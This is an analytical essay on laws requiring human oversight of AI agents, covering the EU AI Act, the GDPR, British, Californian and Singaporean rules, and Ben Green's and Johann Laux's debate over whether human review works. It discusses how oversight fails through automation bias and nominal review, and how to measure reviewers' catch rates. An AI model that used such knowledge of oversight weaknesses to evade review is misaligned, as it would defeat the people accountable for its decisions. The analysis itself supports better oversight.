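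The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who relies on the first adds little. The rule also means that more true matches go unconfirmed. If two checkers work independently and each confirms 95 per cent of true matches, both will confirm only about 90 per cent.

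The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the safeguard where people need it most.

### What the deployer has to do

Under the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these terms, but an employee who needs a manager's consent to change a plan arguably lacks the authority, and one who has 20 seconds to review each plan arguably lacks the support.

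Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could present a serious risk. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and they must tell people if a system helps to make decisions about them.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much responsibility for automation bias on providers, although design and context both cause it. The provider of the hardship agent can improve the screen, but the electricity company decides whether 14 people or seven will review 1,000 plans a day. The provider could write a limit of 72 plans a day per reviewer into its instructions, which the company would have a duty to follow. But the limit would make the product more expensive to use, so the provider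 has little reason to set one. The company could also point to Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

### Which agents count, and from when

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as medical devices.

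The regulation gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. For now, companies can use guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

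Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. A system that reaches the market before the duties start to apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the same exemption covers further copies of that system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that a private company buys in November 2027 could therefore run for years without being subject to Article 14. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether regulators count that as a significant change.

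A related duty already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, who must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. The July regulation removed the requirement to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of literacy.

The Act has no separate class for agents, so it classifies them by their intended use. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a software company's summary of the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that decide on access to education, manage workers, assess eligibility for public benefits or judge creditworthiness. It also includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The hardship agent handles bills and doesn't control the grid, so it is probably not a safety component. It is open to argument whether estimating what a household can repay amounts to judging its creditworthiness. If a city council used the same agent to decide who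 receives a hardship grant, the agent would be much more clearly high-risk.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, high-risk systems must have human oversight to comply, and adding an approval step doesn't move a system into a lower-risk class. The guidelines also call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting one decision among several agents whose individual parts look harmless.

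The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, that is, use automated means to evaluate personal aspects such as their economic situation. An agent that estimates a family's spare income profiles people, so it is not exempt.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. A deployer that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose its provider excluded can legally become its provider, and must then meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. The guidelines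 are not binding, and the Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 July 2026.

### When a proposal is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers many of the same decisions as the AI Act. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who recommends the GDPR as a guide for companies planning human oversight.

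Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data, which a hardship file will contain if someone in the household depends on electrical medical equipment.

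Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role in these decisions was much more than symbolic.

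The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

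The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

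The judgment concerned two companies, but here the same company uses the hardship agent and employs the person who approves its plans. A court would therefore be more likely to ask whether the employee's involvement was meaningful. The judgment's reasoning still applies fairly well. If employees draw strongly on the agent's proposals, the proposal could be the decision that Article 22 covers, even though a person signs it.

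A high approval rate doesn't prove that an agent is in effect the sole decision-maker, because careful reviewers also approve most of an accurate agent's plans. If a court looked only at how often people follow a system, a more accurate system would look more like a sole decision-maker, however carefully people checked it. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent on each case, which documents they opened, and what they did with wrong proposals.

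The electricity company would be unwise to base its legal position on this evidence. If employees approve nearly every plan, it is safer to assume that Article 22 applies, identify which exception allows the decision, and give every customer an easy way to reach someone who can change the plan. This costs little if the company already runs a telephone line for complaints. Unlike arguing about the word "solely", it also protects customers when the employee's review fails.

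### Britain, California and Singapore

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The changes, made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

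The British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The statute therefore addresses nominal review, but leaves ministers, the regulator and the courts to decide most of what counts as meaningful.

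California defines human involvement more precisely. The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions, but California's privacy agency has adopted rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about a person without human involvement. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who can't or doesn't open the customer's file would fail this test.

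Where the rules apply, the business must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out. For many decisions, it can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The rules cover financial services, which they define to include instalment payment plans, so they might well cover a Californian version of the hardship desk. But a business whose reviewers pass the three-part test is exempt from these duties, which gives it a reason to document careful review whether or not it takes place.

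Singapore has no comparable statute for agents, and companies can ignore IMDA's voluntary framework without breaking the law. But the framework deals with agents directly, whereas the European, British and Californian rules were written for decisions and scores. It recommends approval at significant checkpoints, training for overseers in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. Such an audit comes closer to measuring a catch rate than anything in Article 14.

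### Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these laws assume that a suitably qualified person can do the job. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by automated means, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some required that human involvement be "meaningful". The argument against them runs roughly as follows:

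1. Governments accept algorithms in important decisions, despite known flaws, on the condition that people oversee them.
2. People can't perform this oversight reliably. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often do so wrongly or unfairly.
3. The oversight therefore leaves in place many of the flaws that it was supposed to correct.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected, and blame for errors falls on front-line staff.
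5. A rule that requires human oversight can therefore do more harm than good unless somebody first shows that the oversight works.

Green's claim about human ability has strong support, including from later research on language models. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. But "can't" is too strong in general, because people in other experiments caught half or more of the errors, and a simple warning display improved physicians' scores in one trial. Performance depends on the task, the workload and the screen, so nobody should assume oversight works in a particular office without testing it there. This weaker claim is enough to support Green's conclusion.

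The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done without the rules, and for most systems nobody knows. In court, Cigna relied on its doctors' signatures, which at least shows how human oversight could legitimise a bad system in a private company.

Green proposes a remedy with two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only if they approved. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight and calls it promising.

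### Replies to Green

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes building distrust of them into AI oversight, so that the system as a whole still works when an individual overseer fails. He takes the idea from democracies, which don't trust officials to be wise and honest and so limit their terms, make them give reasons, have groups take important decisions and let courts review the results.

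Laux also distinguishes two jobs that laws tend to treat as one. In the first, there is no decision until a person makes it, as when an employee has to approve a plan. In the second, a person corrects a decision that already stands, for example after a complaint. The person approving plans needs safeguards against rushing and being swayed by the agent's answer, while the person handling complaints needs to be independent of whoever approved the plan. At the hardship desk, Laux's principles might mean rotating reviewers, having two people decide the largest cases, and publishing how often complaints succeed.

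Green and Laux both want institutions to stop relying on one attentive person, but they differ over what should happen when the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has proved its case. Laux's approach could let it operate under checks that expose failures later. That is reasonable when an error is easy to find and repair, such as a wrong instalment, but much less so for an arrest or a disconnection, where the harm is done by the time the checks reveal it.

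Another reply is that Green's standard may demand too much of the algorithm alone. Officials who would decide without it also make mistakes, which usually nobody has measured. An agency that rejects an algorithm for lack of proof and returns to a slower, less accurate manual process also harms people. Green's first stage can account for this, as long as the written justification compares the system with the process it would replace rather than with perfection.

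The remedy also works poorly for private companies. A city council can put an algorithm to a public vote, but the electricity company has no voters, and its customers may have no other supplier. A regulator would have to act for the public, as regulators already do when they approve prices.

Gaube, Laux and colleagues offer a standard that both sides could use. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than by whether somebody holds the role. Citing Green, they acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings, and they leave open what should happen then. For a high-risk use, the natural answer is that the deployer shouldn't be able to satisfy the law by appointing someone to do an impossible job.

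### Evidence a regulator could demand

A company could probably now show a regulator a job description, a training certificate and a screenshot of the stop button, but none of these reveals whether reviewers stop errors. A regulator could ask for the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, separately for each serious kind of error, along with the agent's own accuracy. It should not set one minimum catch rate for every company, because a rate that improves a poor agent's decisions can make a good agent's decisions worse.

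Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of planted errors on a quiet training day may catch far fewer when they have 72 cases to finish, so the company should test them during ordinary work and disclose how much time they had. The regulator should also ask how the agent performs without review and how trained staff perform without the agent. Otherwise the regulator can't tell whether the review adds anything, or whether the whole arrangement is better than the one it replaced.

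Small tests can make weak evidence look convincing. Suppose the electricity company reports that its reviewers caught 48 of 96 planted errors and spoiled 19 of 950 sound plans. On a normal day with 50 wrong plans, they would repair 25 and spoil 19, a gain of six. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of about four plans to a gain of about 16, so the company has not yet shown that its reviewers help. It would need nearly three times as much data to rule out a gain of zero, assuming the rates stayed the same.

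A regulator shouldn't rely on complaints to find wrong decisions, because most people may never appeal. Cigna expected this of its patients. The regulator could draw its own random sample of finished cases and have independent experts decide them again from the files. It could also submit test cases under invented names, so that the company couldn't make the test easy by choosing the errors itself.

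The evidence should expire when the agent's model, the reviewers' workload or the kind of customer changes. If a company can't show that its review works, the regulator could require more staff, restrict the agent to actions that are easy to reverse, or order the company to stop using the agent for that decision.

The EU could ask for most of this without a new law. Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply in practice. The Commission could use them to explain that "effectively" refers to measured results. It has until December 2027, when the first of these duties takes effect.
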